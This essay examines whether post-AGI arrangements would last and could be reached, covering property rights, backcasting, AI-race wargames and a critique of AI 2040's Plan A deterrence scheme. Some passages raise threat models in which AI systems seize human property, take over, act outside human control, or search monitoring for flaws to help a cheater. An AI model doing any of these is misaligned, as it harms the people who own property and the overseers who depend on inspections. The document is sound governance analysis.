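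The objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence. A strike works only while somebody needs the strikers, so resistance is likely to be strongest early on. Its success may depend on the institutions people build during that time. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast one of the reasons governments had for listening to citizens. But Norway still needs its workers, so it is only a partial test.

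Replacing human labour with AI may also make some arrangements more durable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that this would weaken society's incentive to care about people and make existing powers more effective and entrenched. In the five-company world, the companies could become less likely to lose their dominance in any given year, while the dividend became more likely to end.

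### Selection against costly values

Even if AI systems faithfully do what their owners want, so that people lose their jobs but not their influence, competition could still favour owners with some values over others. Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The traits that spread best become the most common, and much of what people care about, such as play, art and perhaps consciousness, may one day put those who keep it at a disadvantage. Bostrom imagines digital minds that hand over one ability after another to specialised software because the software works better, until the economy is still productive but nobody in it experiences anything.

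Carlsmith calls the opposing view the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, good values needn't lose influence, because people who hold them can copy any strategy that works for their rivals and use what they gain for different ends.

The assumption fails if holding certain values is itself a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith's "locusts", which want only to grow and consume, might burn up a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse to do that. A society would face milder versions of this problem if it refused to lie to its rivals, had fragile human bodies to protect, or stopped to think about whether its plans were right.

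Small differences in growth add up over long periods. Suppose two societies start out equally wealthy, and one grows by 5% a year while the other spends more on leisure and care and grows by 4%. The slower one has 28% of their combined wealth after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. But it also becomes about fifty times richer in the first century, so its people may notice nothing wrong until the other society wants something they own.

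How much this matters depends on whether a small society can defend itself. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's expected value by only about a fifth. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare. On Earth, the survival of small states beside large neighbours gives some hope, but many survived partly because conquest was expensive, and AI could change that.

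A treaty could stop an arms race because all sides would prefer to spend less on weapons. It would do little about locusts, which don't see the waste as a cost. Somebody would have to prevent such values from arising, or keep those who hold them weak. Bostrom's answer is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could be democratic and could tax or forbid ruthless forms of competition. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably require considerable control over competition but finds this frightening, because the same powers could produce tyranny or stagnation. Anyone who relies on such an authority to prevent erosion has to explain what would stop the authority from locking in its own mistakes.

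### Would property rights protect people?

In many hopeful scenarios, people live on income from shares, land or data centres after machines take over the work. That income depends on the AI systems, or whoever controls them, continuing to respect ownership. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights, perhaps after a conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that redistribution policies would then be irrelevant. Its survey of those policies assumes that AI does not take over in this way.

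Guive Assadi is more hopeful in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026). Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that AI systems should have property rights because they would then have a stake in the security of property in general. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* says that if expropriation becomes normal, everyone fears being next. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, worth about a trillion dollars, but Assadi says they don't because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. When the Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

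Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on AI systems wanting to trade with people, but Assadi's would work even if people had nothing left to sell. Assadi argues that AI systems that are useful today would expect better ones to replace them, so they would not want a rule that lets those who are productive rob those who are obsolete.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, doubts that people would benefit from this rule. AI systems might distinguish between those that have contributed something and those that never could, or engineers might keep upgrading old systems so that none became obsolete. People also kill pigs without worrying about the example this sets for future AI. Assadi replies that people, unlike pigs, can understand a contract and respect others' rights. Amazon doesn't seize an ice cream seller's ice cream, even though the seller doesn't understand how Amazon works. Filan suspects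 that a much more capable AI might see people as more like the pig than the ice cream seller.

The less property people own, the less fear of being next it takes to deter AI systems from seizing it. Suppose people own a share s of all property, and AI systems could seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each would multiply its wealth by 1 / (1 − s). If the precedent adds a probability p that each later loses everything, they gain on average only if p is less than s. The precedent must therefore add a 50% risk to deter them when people own half the world, but only a 1% risk when people own 1%. Human property may be safest when it has become a small part of the economy, provided AI systems still see a seizure from people as a threat to themselves.

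People's share could well shrink that far without any theft. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares future human owners to the landed aristocracy, which had most of the capital and political power before the Industrial Revolution and lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries peacefully. New fortunes came from factories and railways, and the aristocrats couldn't invest in every new firm. If existing owners keep 99% of the wealth in each round of growth, their share falls to 37% after a hundred rounds. If they keep half, which is closer to historical experience according to the essay, it falls to 3% after five rounds, which would pass sooner if growth were faster.

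Owners may also lose control of what they still own. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and the gap would widen if the managers were AI systems working too fast for any person to follow. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* still predicts that most people would become much richer during such a transition. If people's share of wealth halved each time the economy grew tenfold, their wealth would still grow fivefold each time. Property rights therefore look more likely to preserve people's comfort than their power, and people without power could do little to defend those rights if AI systems stopped respecting them.

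### A checklist for durability

An analyst who doubts that an arrangement will last can start with three questions.

- What selects against it? The analyst should name a competitor that would gain by ignoring the arrangement and estimate how much faster it would grow. In the five-company world, this might be a company outside the treaty that pays no dividend. The cost of the dividend matters much less if the members can deny outsiders chips and customers.

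- Who pays to maintain it? Inspections, dividends and deterrence cost money every year, and those who pay need a continuing reason to do so. A government may fund a dividend gladly while its citizens can vote it out or go on strike. The harder case is the same government forty years later, when machines do the work and guard the ministries.

- What happens if one guarantor fails? Suppose each of the five companies has a 1% chance per year of dropping out of the treaty. If the treaty needs all five, its chance of lasting a century is about 0.7%. If any three are enough and a replacement joins within a year, it is about 99.9%, provided the failures are independent. A 0.2% yearly chance of something that brings down all five at once lowers it to about 82%. The companies would therefore be unwise to let the same AI model run all their inspections.

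## Testing whether the scenario can be reached from the present

An arrangement that would last for decades may still be impossible to set up. The parties have to pass through intermediate stages to get there from today's world, and a party may do better by stopping at one of those stages. If the others expect this, they won't start.

A treaty that both sides would keep may still be unreachable if the wrong side has to move first. Suppose state A is ahead of state B in a race to AGI. Racing is worth 1 to each, and a treaty with inspections would be worth 3 to each, but one state has to open its data centres before the other. If B opens first, A can use what it learns to sabotage B's projects and win the race, which gives A 4 and B 0. A prefers this to the treaty, so B never opens first and both stay at 1. If A opens first, B can use what it learns to catch up, but a close race is worth only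 2 to B. B therefore prefers to complete the treaty, and A, expecting this, has reason to open first.

The equilibrium, defection and durability tests would miss this difference because they start with the treaty already in force. The reachability test covers the steps before the treaty takes effect.

### Working backwards from the goal

Backcasting identifies the steps between the present and a future scenario by starting from the scenario and working backward. The energy researcher John Robinson proposed it in *Energy backcasting* (1982), building on Amory Lovins's work on "soft" energy paths in the 1970s. Analysts choose a policy goal and work out how a country could meet it, rather than extending current trends. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the same method for environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead, which is about the range of most post-AGI scenarios.

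*Backcasting*, a worksheet from the UK government, turns the idea into a group exercise. Participants describe a preferred future, then spend 40 to 50 minutes building a timeline back to the present. For each change, they work out what had to happen to make it possible.

For the five-company treaty, the last step before the goal is for inspectors to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden system. To do that, they need equipment that can identify what a data centre is running without exposing trade secrets. Engineers first have to invent and test that equipment, and somebody has to pay them. The companies' home states also have to agree on the limit, which requires a way to measure how capable a system is. The treaty therefore depends on research that has to start years before anyone signs.

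Backcasting is weaker at showing who would take each step and why. In a paper for a project on the future of the Georgia Basin, the region around Vancouver, LeRoy observes that backcasts are often only weakly linked to present policy-making. A timeline may include government funding for verification research in 2028 without naming a minister who wants to provide it. Guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also warns that people can be too optimistic even when they work backwards. Someone who knows that the treaty gets signed can easily believe that the parties agreed to negotiate.

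### Writing the story forwards

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post from October 2025, recommends that anyone who proposes a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures, this method tests one plan. Working forward, the writer asks at each point, "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" If some actor has a better option, the writer must explain why that actor doesn't take it, or go back and change the story.

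Some proposals contain no plan. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI may contain little beyond approval of democracy. Other proposals stop too early. Many strategies aim to beat China to AGI, but the essayist Gwern, whom the post quotes, asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. It could hack China's AI projects, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Each choice leads to a different world, so winning the race doesn't by itself determine the outcome.

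Writing a story can also expose a bad analogy. A government might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, because workers replaced by earlier machines eventually found new jobs. A writer who continues the story has to say how long automated researchers would take to build robots that could do the new jobs too. A story can also show that a policy leaves the main danger untouched. Suppose a company doubts that its best AI system is safe, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making the company liable for damage would probably not decide what it did next. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law might help with other dangers, and considers story-writing most useful for plans that claim to solve the whole problem.

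The flaw that matters most for reachability is an actor that ignores its incentives for no stated reason. For example, a writer who has two countries sign a safety agreement may forget that both were racing the day before and are probably looking for a way out of it.

The AI Futures Project also found an inconsistency in its draft scenario about what the US government should do. The draft had the United States and China agree to pause before either built an AI that could program better than any human. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group went back and added a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American vaccine programme of 2020. This also changed which policies the group recommended for the present.

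That repair made the pause more plausible, but it added a step that someone needs a reason to take. A government would have to pay for verification research before deciding whether it wanted a pause. It might do so because the research is cheap compared with an arms race and keeps the option of a pause open. A company that expected to win the race might lobby against the research because it keeps that option open. The writer therefore has to check the new step as carefully as the one it was meant to fix.

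The AI Futures Project concedes that the method has drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and busy officials may not finish it. Readers can get stuck on details that don't matter, because a story doesn't show which parts the writer is sure of. Writers may become more confident as they fill in the details, yet still be confused about the parts the story skips. The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk is that people become attached to one scenario, so it recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. It also treats a plausible story as necessary but not sufficient, like the blueprint a builder must submit when bidding for a contract.

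One reader objected that the equilibrium question fails for leaders who act on ego or whim. A public insult from Xi Jinping to Donald Trump would hardly change either country's interests, but the reader was sure it would change American policy. The AI Futures Project allows for irrational actors, provided the writer explains their behaviour. The objection is probably stronger for the path to a final arrangement than for the arrangement itself. A treaty that lasts thirty years will outlast several leaders, so their quirks may partly average out, but it has to be agreed in a particular year by whoever is in office then.

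### How Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027

The AI Futures Project practised on a forecast before it turned to recommendations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race to build superhuman AI that ends in one of two ways. The team wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

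The writers say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. Their first draft ended badly, in what became the "race" ending. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending, which went through several versions, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. How accurate the forecast has been is a separate question from how they wrote it.

A story written without a fixed ending is more useful for judging reachability, because the writer has no reason to make a government sign a treaty just to reach a chosen outcome. The slowdown ending had a goal, as every recommended plan does, so the writers could have made some of its steps too easy without noticing. Anyone who writes a plan could partly copy the first method by writing forwards from the present several times without trying to reach the goal, and noting where each draft turns away from it. If four out of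 five drafts fail because the leading company refuses to share its research, getting the company to share is the step that needs the most work.

### The arithmetic of long paths

Long paths are improbable for the same reason detailed scenarios are. If a plan needs eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all eight succeed is only about 17%. Each step would need about a 92% chance of success for the whole plan to have an even chance.

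The result is very sensitive to small errors in the estimate for each step. If the writer was slightly too hopeful and each step has a 70% chance, the total falls to 6%. If each step has a 90% chance, the total rises to 43%. Few people can tell a 70% chance from a 90% chance in a kind of negotiation that has never taken place.

But 17% is too low if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the great powers are willing to cooperate, and that each step has a 95% chance of success if they are and a 65% chance if they aren't. The first step still has an 80% chance, but the chance of completing all eight is now about 35%. Success at the first step is evidence that the powers are willing to cooperate, which makes success at the second more likely.

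Second attempts help even more. If the parties can try each step twice, with an independent 80% chance of success each time, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole path 72% of the time. A plan that leaves time to recover from a failed summit may therefore be far more likely to succeed than one that needs every meeting to go well, though a race to AGI can take that time away.

People tend to overlook this arithmetic because detail makes a story easier to believe. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one form of this error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. Most people who read the description thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement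 than to be a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Experts made the same mistake about politics. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways relations could come to be suspended. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the outcome easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the related danger that people consider an event more likely once they have pictured it in detail.

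This is a good argument against believing a detailed scenario because it is vivid, but a weaker one against writing such a scenario. A plan summed up as "the great powers agree to a pause" still depends on verification, ratification and compliance, even if its author never lists them. When the steps are listed, critics can see which one to attack. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose concrete predictions partly for this reason, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The low probability also applies only to the exact story. A goal that parties can reach by several routes is more likely than any one of those routes.

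### Putting numbers on the branches

A forecasting tree can include several routes to the scenario. The probability of each branch depends on what happened earlier in the tree. The table gives invented numbers for a treaty that governments may sign with or without working verification.

| | Verification is ready in time (60%) | Verification is not ready (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments then sign | 50% | 20% |
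| Chance that a signed treaty lasts ten years | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching a lasting treaty by this route | 21% | 2.4% |

The two routes add up to about 23%. The tree also shows how much each step matters. Raising the chance that verification is ready from 60% to 90% brings the total to 32%, while raising the chance that governments sign, once verification is ready, from 50% to 80% brings it to 36%. With these numbers, diplomacy would be the better investment if both improvements cost the same.

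*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends building forecasts around conditional questions like these. It points out that officials learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether their actions would change that chance. It recommends asking how the forecast changes under different investments or diplomatic choices, and using the results to structure scenarios.

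However, a conditional probability doesn't show what causes what. In the example, governments are more likely to sign when verification is ready, but perhaps only because governments that want a treaty also pay for verification. If a charity developed the equipment instead, the chance of signing might stay close to 20%. The probabilities are also hard to check because, as Sarma and colleagues note, there are few resolved AGI forecasts to test a forecaster's judgement against. A tree can still help two people who disagree on the total find the branch that accounts for the difference.

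### Finding the steps that players refuse to take

Someone who writes a scenario alone has to imagine every party's motives, and may assume too easily that a party standing in the way would give in. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the parties and decide, turn by turn, what each would do. If a plan needs the leading company to pause, the person playing that company can refuse. The AI Futures Project says its own exercise produces stories that are roughly in equilibrium because each player follows their role's incentives.

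*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews ways of thinking about the future of AI, from films to expert surveys. It finds no tool that reliably predicts that future, but suggests that workshops, scenarios and role-play may be the most promising if they are realistic and draw on data and several fields. This work led to Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

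Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. It can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

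Players often balked at the steps that hopeful scenarios require. They agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and defections were common in those games. The facilitator told each party how hard the verification system made cheating, then asked it in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to prevent deployment.

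Negotiations near the end of the game usually failed, and when teams did draft a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it. Teams did better when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on rigorous verification. Pausing before anyone reached AGI also often led to better outcomes, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider a pause perhaps less realistic. A plan that relies on restraint in the last few months before AGI therefore looks much harder to carry out than one in which the parties bind themselves earlier.

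The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often depends on a promise that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will leave other states their autonomy. Without such a promise, a state that is losing the race may fear for its existence and attack. But the facilitators could not say what would stop the winner from breaking the promise. A scenario that relies on one therefore faces the commitment problem again just before it reaches the good outcome.

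These findings have serious limitations. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and wrote up their own impressions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Some results also follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, and they gave each team conditions for victory. A player in the final turn can gamble on an unsafe system without living in the world that follows. The fact that no team delayed deployment is therefore weak evidence of what a real company would do.

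The players may also distort the results. About half of the games took place in Britain, and players from the United States and Europe were less comfortable playing China. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and ended agreements, but the facilitators noticed that even American players were bad at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's. So this result can't show how likely a planned treaty is to fail after an election, but it is a reason to check whether the treaty would survive one.

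### RAND's Infinite Potential games

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's games of the same name, which focus on what a government would need in a crisis. Each game takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They discuss a crisis and recommend a response, then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Notetakers record which judgements the players' decisions depend on, and which capabilities and plans the players wish they had. In some runs, players finish by backcasting from the crisis to work out what could have prevented it.

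Smith and colleagues ran one scenario four times, with players advising the US president after a huge cyberattack. The players didn't learn until the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it, and before then they considered incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China to stop it from spreading. A scenario in which a shared disaster brings the great powers together must therefore include an earlier step in which governments become able to quickly identify who or what caused an attack.

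*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or slowing down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Whether officials would take a given step can therefore depend on what they believe about the danger, even if they have identical information.

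The largest set covers economic disruption. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. It concludes that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers, and the report adds that this could overwhelm existing safety nets.

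This matters for scenarios in which everyone lives on a dividend, because the state may not have set up the payments by the time people lose their jobs. But the players' agreement is weak evidence of how likely such disruption is, because RAND's researchers had written it into the scenarios the players were responding to. The games are better evidence that people with relevant experience could not find adequate tools when they looked for them.

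Girven, of the RAND team, says the purpose of these games is "not prediction but preparedness". Tabletop exercises can't give the probability of a step, because the designers choose the starting point and the players differ from real leaders in what they know and what they stand to lose. Repeating a game with new players doesn't remove a bias in the scenario. Researchers have tested role-play as a forecasting method, but mostly on conflicts much closer to past experience than a race to AGI is. A player's refusal to take a step is most useful as a question for the scenario's writer, who should be able to say what would make a real leader act differently.

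### Comparing the required pace with precedent

Players may agree to every step and still have too little time to take them all. Climate researchers have developed a way to check for this, because many of their scenarios require energy systems to change very quickly. Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp, who study energy transitions, argue that any claim of feasibility should specify what is feasible, when and where, and for whom. They compare the change a scenario requires with similar changes in the past. If a scenario requires a country to close its coal plants twice as fast as any comparable country has, it needs an explanation of what would be different this time.

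Elina Brutschin and colleagues turned this approach into a scoring system in 2021. They chose 24 indicators covering geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional limits, and used past data and earlier research to set the levels at which a required change becomes a concern. They applied the indicators to scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C. Institutional limits, which such scenarios often leave out, were a major concern. For example, a government may be able to afford a carbon tax but lack the capacity to enforce it. They also found that early action was more disruptive at first but avoided larger and more persistent problems later in the century.

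Past treaties are also precedents for how quickly states could agree on AI. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals took effect about 15 months after countries first signed it in 1987. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes intrusive inspections, opened for signature in January 1993 after more than a decade of negotiation, and took effect in April 1997. If a scenario has rival states negotiate, ratify and start enforcing an AI treaty within six months, they would have to move much faster than in either case. They might, if the treaty involved two governments rather than a hundred. Fear of AGI might also speed things up, although time pressure made agreement harder in the late negotiations in Intelligence Rising.

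Precedent can also mislead. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine development had taken about four years, so a test based on precedent would have raised serious doubts about a COVID-19 vaccine within a year. Several companies developed one in that time, helped by years of earlier research and by governments that paid for factories before the trials were finished. A crash programme for verification technology could plausibly also beat precedent, since money and parallel work can speed up research. But a treaty also needs the consent of a rival that may gain by waiting, and extra funding doesn't remove that motive.

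## The tests applied to AI 2040's Plan A

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI, which delays superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly all mental work) from 2030 to 2040.

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. It predicts what would happen if they did. For example, the scenario gives foreigners a much smaller dividend than Americans. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run, as he explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but he thinks unequal ones are more realistic. Critics can therefore fault the scenario if the deal wouldn't work as described, but not because governments are unlikely to sign it.

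### What Plan A proposes

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario year by year. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Chip makers and owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each side inspects the other's sites. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. In the meantime, companies may not train new models, but they can keep running existing ones. Most other countries join what becomes the Consortium, in which each country regulates its own companies.

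Under Plan A, research restarts in 2030 and follows four principles. Countries slow down whenever they need time to make AI safe, companies publish almost all their AI research, and dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth principle is that progress must be reversible, so each side must be able to destroy the other's new data centres.

In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses development there until researchers can make more powerful systems trustworthy. By then machines do about 85% of all work by value. Each American adult receives a dividend that starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035.

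### Do the assumptions fit together?

Plan A combines many developers, working verification and a lasting pact. In the earlier worked example, that combination failed the consistency test because inspectors struggled to watch so many developers. Plan A has inspectors monitor data centres instead of companies. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute that matters for AI progress, so dozens of companies can share sites that inspectors already monitor. If this changes the influence of many developers on verification from -3 to 0, the combination passes.

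That influence could become harmful again as technology improves. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, warns in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a university's computers may one day be enough to train dangerous AI. Verification would then fail, because anyone could hide a few machines. Alexander concludes that the deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

Hidden chips are a more immediate worry. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years should expect today's leading companies, with far more chips, to do it in months. His argument is a good one against continuing on the current path, but it doesn't make the deal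 any safer from a secret project.

The most serious conflict is between prosperity and reversibility. Each side must be willing to destroy data centres on which its own economy increasingly depends. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, points out that each side would have to destroy the chip factories and robots too, or the other side could quickly rebuild. A government would therefore be threatening to destroy most of the physical economy, including the source of its citizens' dividend.

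### What each party would rather do

Alexander gives two reasons for China to sign. It shares American fears about disruption and loss of control, and an enforced tie would suit a country that is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, questions whether China would see itself as losing. The critic estimates that the United States leads by about eight months in AI models, but says China leads in areas including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A Plan A co-author replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. Both countries would still have to want the deal at the same time.

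The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. If so, China might sign an agreement and then cheat, so its signature would be weak evidence that it meant to comply.

The United States would give up a large lead. In Davidson's figures, its share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. American companies would also have to publish their algorithms. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would still have more compute than China, and that Chinese spies probably get the algorithms already. Even so, a president would have to fear the race more than losing most of that lead to accept the deal.

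The scenario assumes such a president. Alexander says the writers stipulated that America would act wisely but required its rivals to behave believably. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He also thinks the scenario treats a shared interest as a bargain that each side has reason to keep. Two governments may both fear uncontrolled AI and still each hope that the other will bear the burden of slowing down.

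Friedman is right that AI 2040 assumes the American decision. His second objection is less convincing, because Plan A gives each side a reason to comply beyond fear of AI. Inspectors would probably notice a breach, and the other side could then destroy the violator's data centres. Whether that is enough to secure compliance depends on the credibility of the threat.

The two governments might also change the deal together at their citizens' expense. Plan A limits the records companies may keep of what people ask their AI systems, but only a small share of compute gets the full protection. One reader of the critique argued that the governments carrying out such a plan would prefer a version without the limits on their own power. An author replied that a consortium including several democracies would be much less bad than a single dictator. But in one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises,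 the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

### How compute destruction should deter a breach

Under mutually assured compute destruction, the United States and China each make their new data centres vulnerable to the other. The United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so each can seize or destroy the other's sites without attacking the other's home territory. New chips also stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the rival country. If Canada or Mongolia refuses to host the data centres, Kokotajlo expects other countries to volunteer in return for money and influence.

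Suppose an American company starts an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. The company has to publish its research logs as it works, so rival companies and foreign governments can see what it is doing. China first protests and threatens sanctions. If the company carries on and the American government won't stop it, China destroys America's new data centres, knowing it will lose its own in return. Both sides then have roughly the compute they had before the deal. If the American government foresees this, it has reason to stop the company at the start.

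The threat can work without being certain. With the harsh punishment in the earlier example, a 17% chance of being stopped in time was enough to deter a cheat. If winning the race were worth ten times as much, the chance would have to be 82%.

The chance of stopping a breach in time falls as compute grows. Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the other side has a 10% chance each day of noticing the breach and destroying the data centres, it would stop the explosion about 77% of the time in 2033 but at most 10% of the time in 2040, which is too rarely to deter a breach even with the smaller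 prize.

Live research logs should make the daily chance of detection much higher than 10%. Kokotajlo prefers them to monthly inspections because a company could do a lot between visits. But Davidson expects a cheat to use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. He suggests building all AI systems to refuse such work. He would also ban countries from keeping troops near their own data centres, so that they couldn't defend the centres after a breach.

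### Where it differs from nuclear deterrence

In a nuclear standoff, each side refrains from attacking because it expects the other to retaliate. If compute destruction worked the same way, neither side would destroy the other's data centres, for fear of losing its own. Davidson points out that Plan A needs the opposite, because otherwise a side that cheated would go unpunished.

Suppose China detects an American breach that has a 20% chance of ending in disaster for China, either because an AI takes over or because America dominates the world. Destroying the data centres would prevent the disaster but wreck much of China's economy, so it is worth doing only if the economic damage is less than 20% as bad as the disaster. In 2030 the damage might be 5% as bad, and China would act. By 2035, with machines doing most of the work, it might be 50% as bad, and China would hold back. These numbers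 are invented, but the threat to destroy the data centres becomes less credible as the economy comes to depend on AI. If America had already copied its new AI system to another site, China would have even less reason to act.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down. He imagines a new pro-AI American president and companies that claim to have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other countries doubt the claim, but not enough to wreck their economies over it, so the United States goes ahead. He considers this better than the present race, because researchers would have had several more years to study safety, and other governments would let the United States proceed only if they thought the risk was fairly low. But they might misjudge the risk, and his greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous system.

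Davidson suggests that as compute grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy most of the economy before anyone could intervene.

False alarms are a particular danger because it is hard to say what counts as a breach. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows the other can detect one. But the LessWrong critic compares an intelligence explosion to a launch that only a panel of quarrelling experts could confirm. One government might see a dangerous experiment where another sees ordinary research.

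A government might also destroy the data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic worries that China could do so if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. By Davidson's figures, the United States would have a motive too. Each country would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If both sides lost their working data centres in 2040, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China, up from less than twice as much.

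Kokotajlo wants destruction to cause such large losses that nobody would use it over a tariff. Powell's model of war supports him, since no shift in power makes fighting worthwhile if the fighting destroys at least half of what the two sides are dividing. But the same losses make it harder for a government to punish a real breach.

A third power catching up would complicate the arrangement. If Europe built some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them on its own. The United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European breach. Davidson adds that the United States couldn't stop Europe and China if they broke the deal together.

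### Should compute grow at all?

Davidson proposes a different version of the deal, which bans new data centres and chip factories and lets AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, a party that wanted to race would first have to build more data centres, which takes time. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he prefers the original because algorithms can't be uninvented, safety methods that worked on old kinds of AI may fail on new ones, and extra compute lets companies use safer designs that are less efficient.

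Davidson agrees that growth in compute is probably safer while the deal holds. But he would start with software, because countries could build data centres later if needed, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. His version looks better on stability alone, provided the improved software doesn't leak to secret projects. Software is easier to steal than a data centre, so leaks could be a serious problem.

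### No procedure for settling disputes

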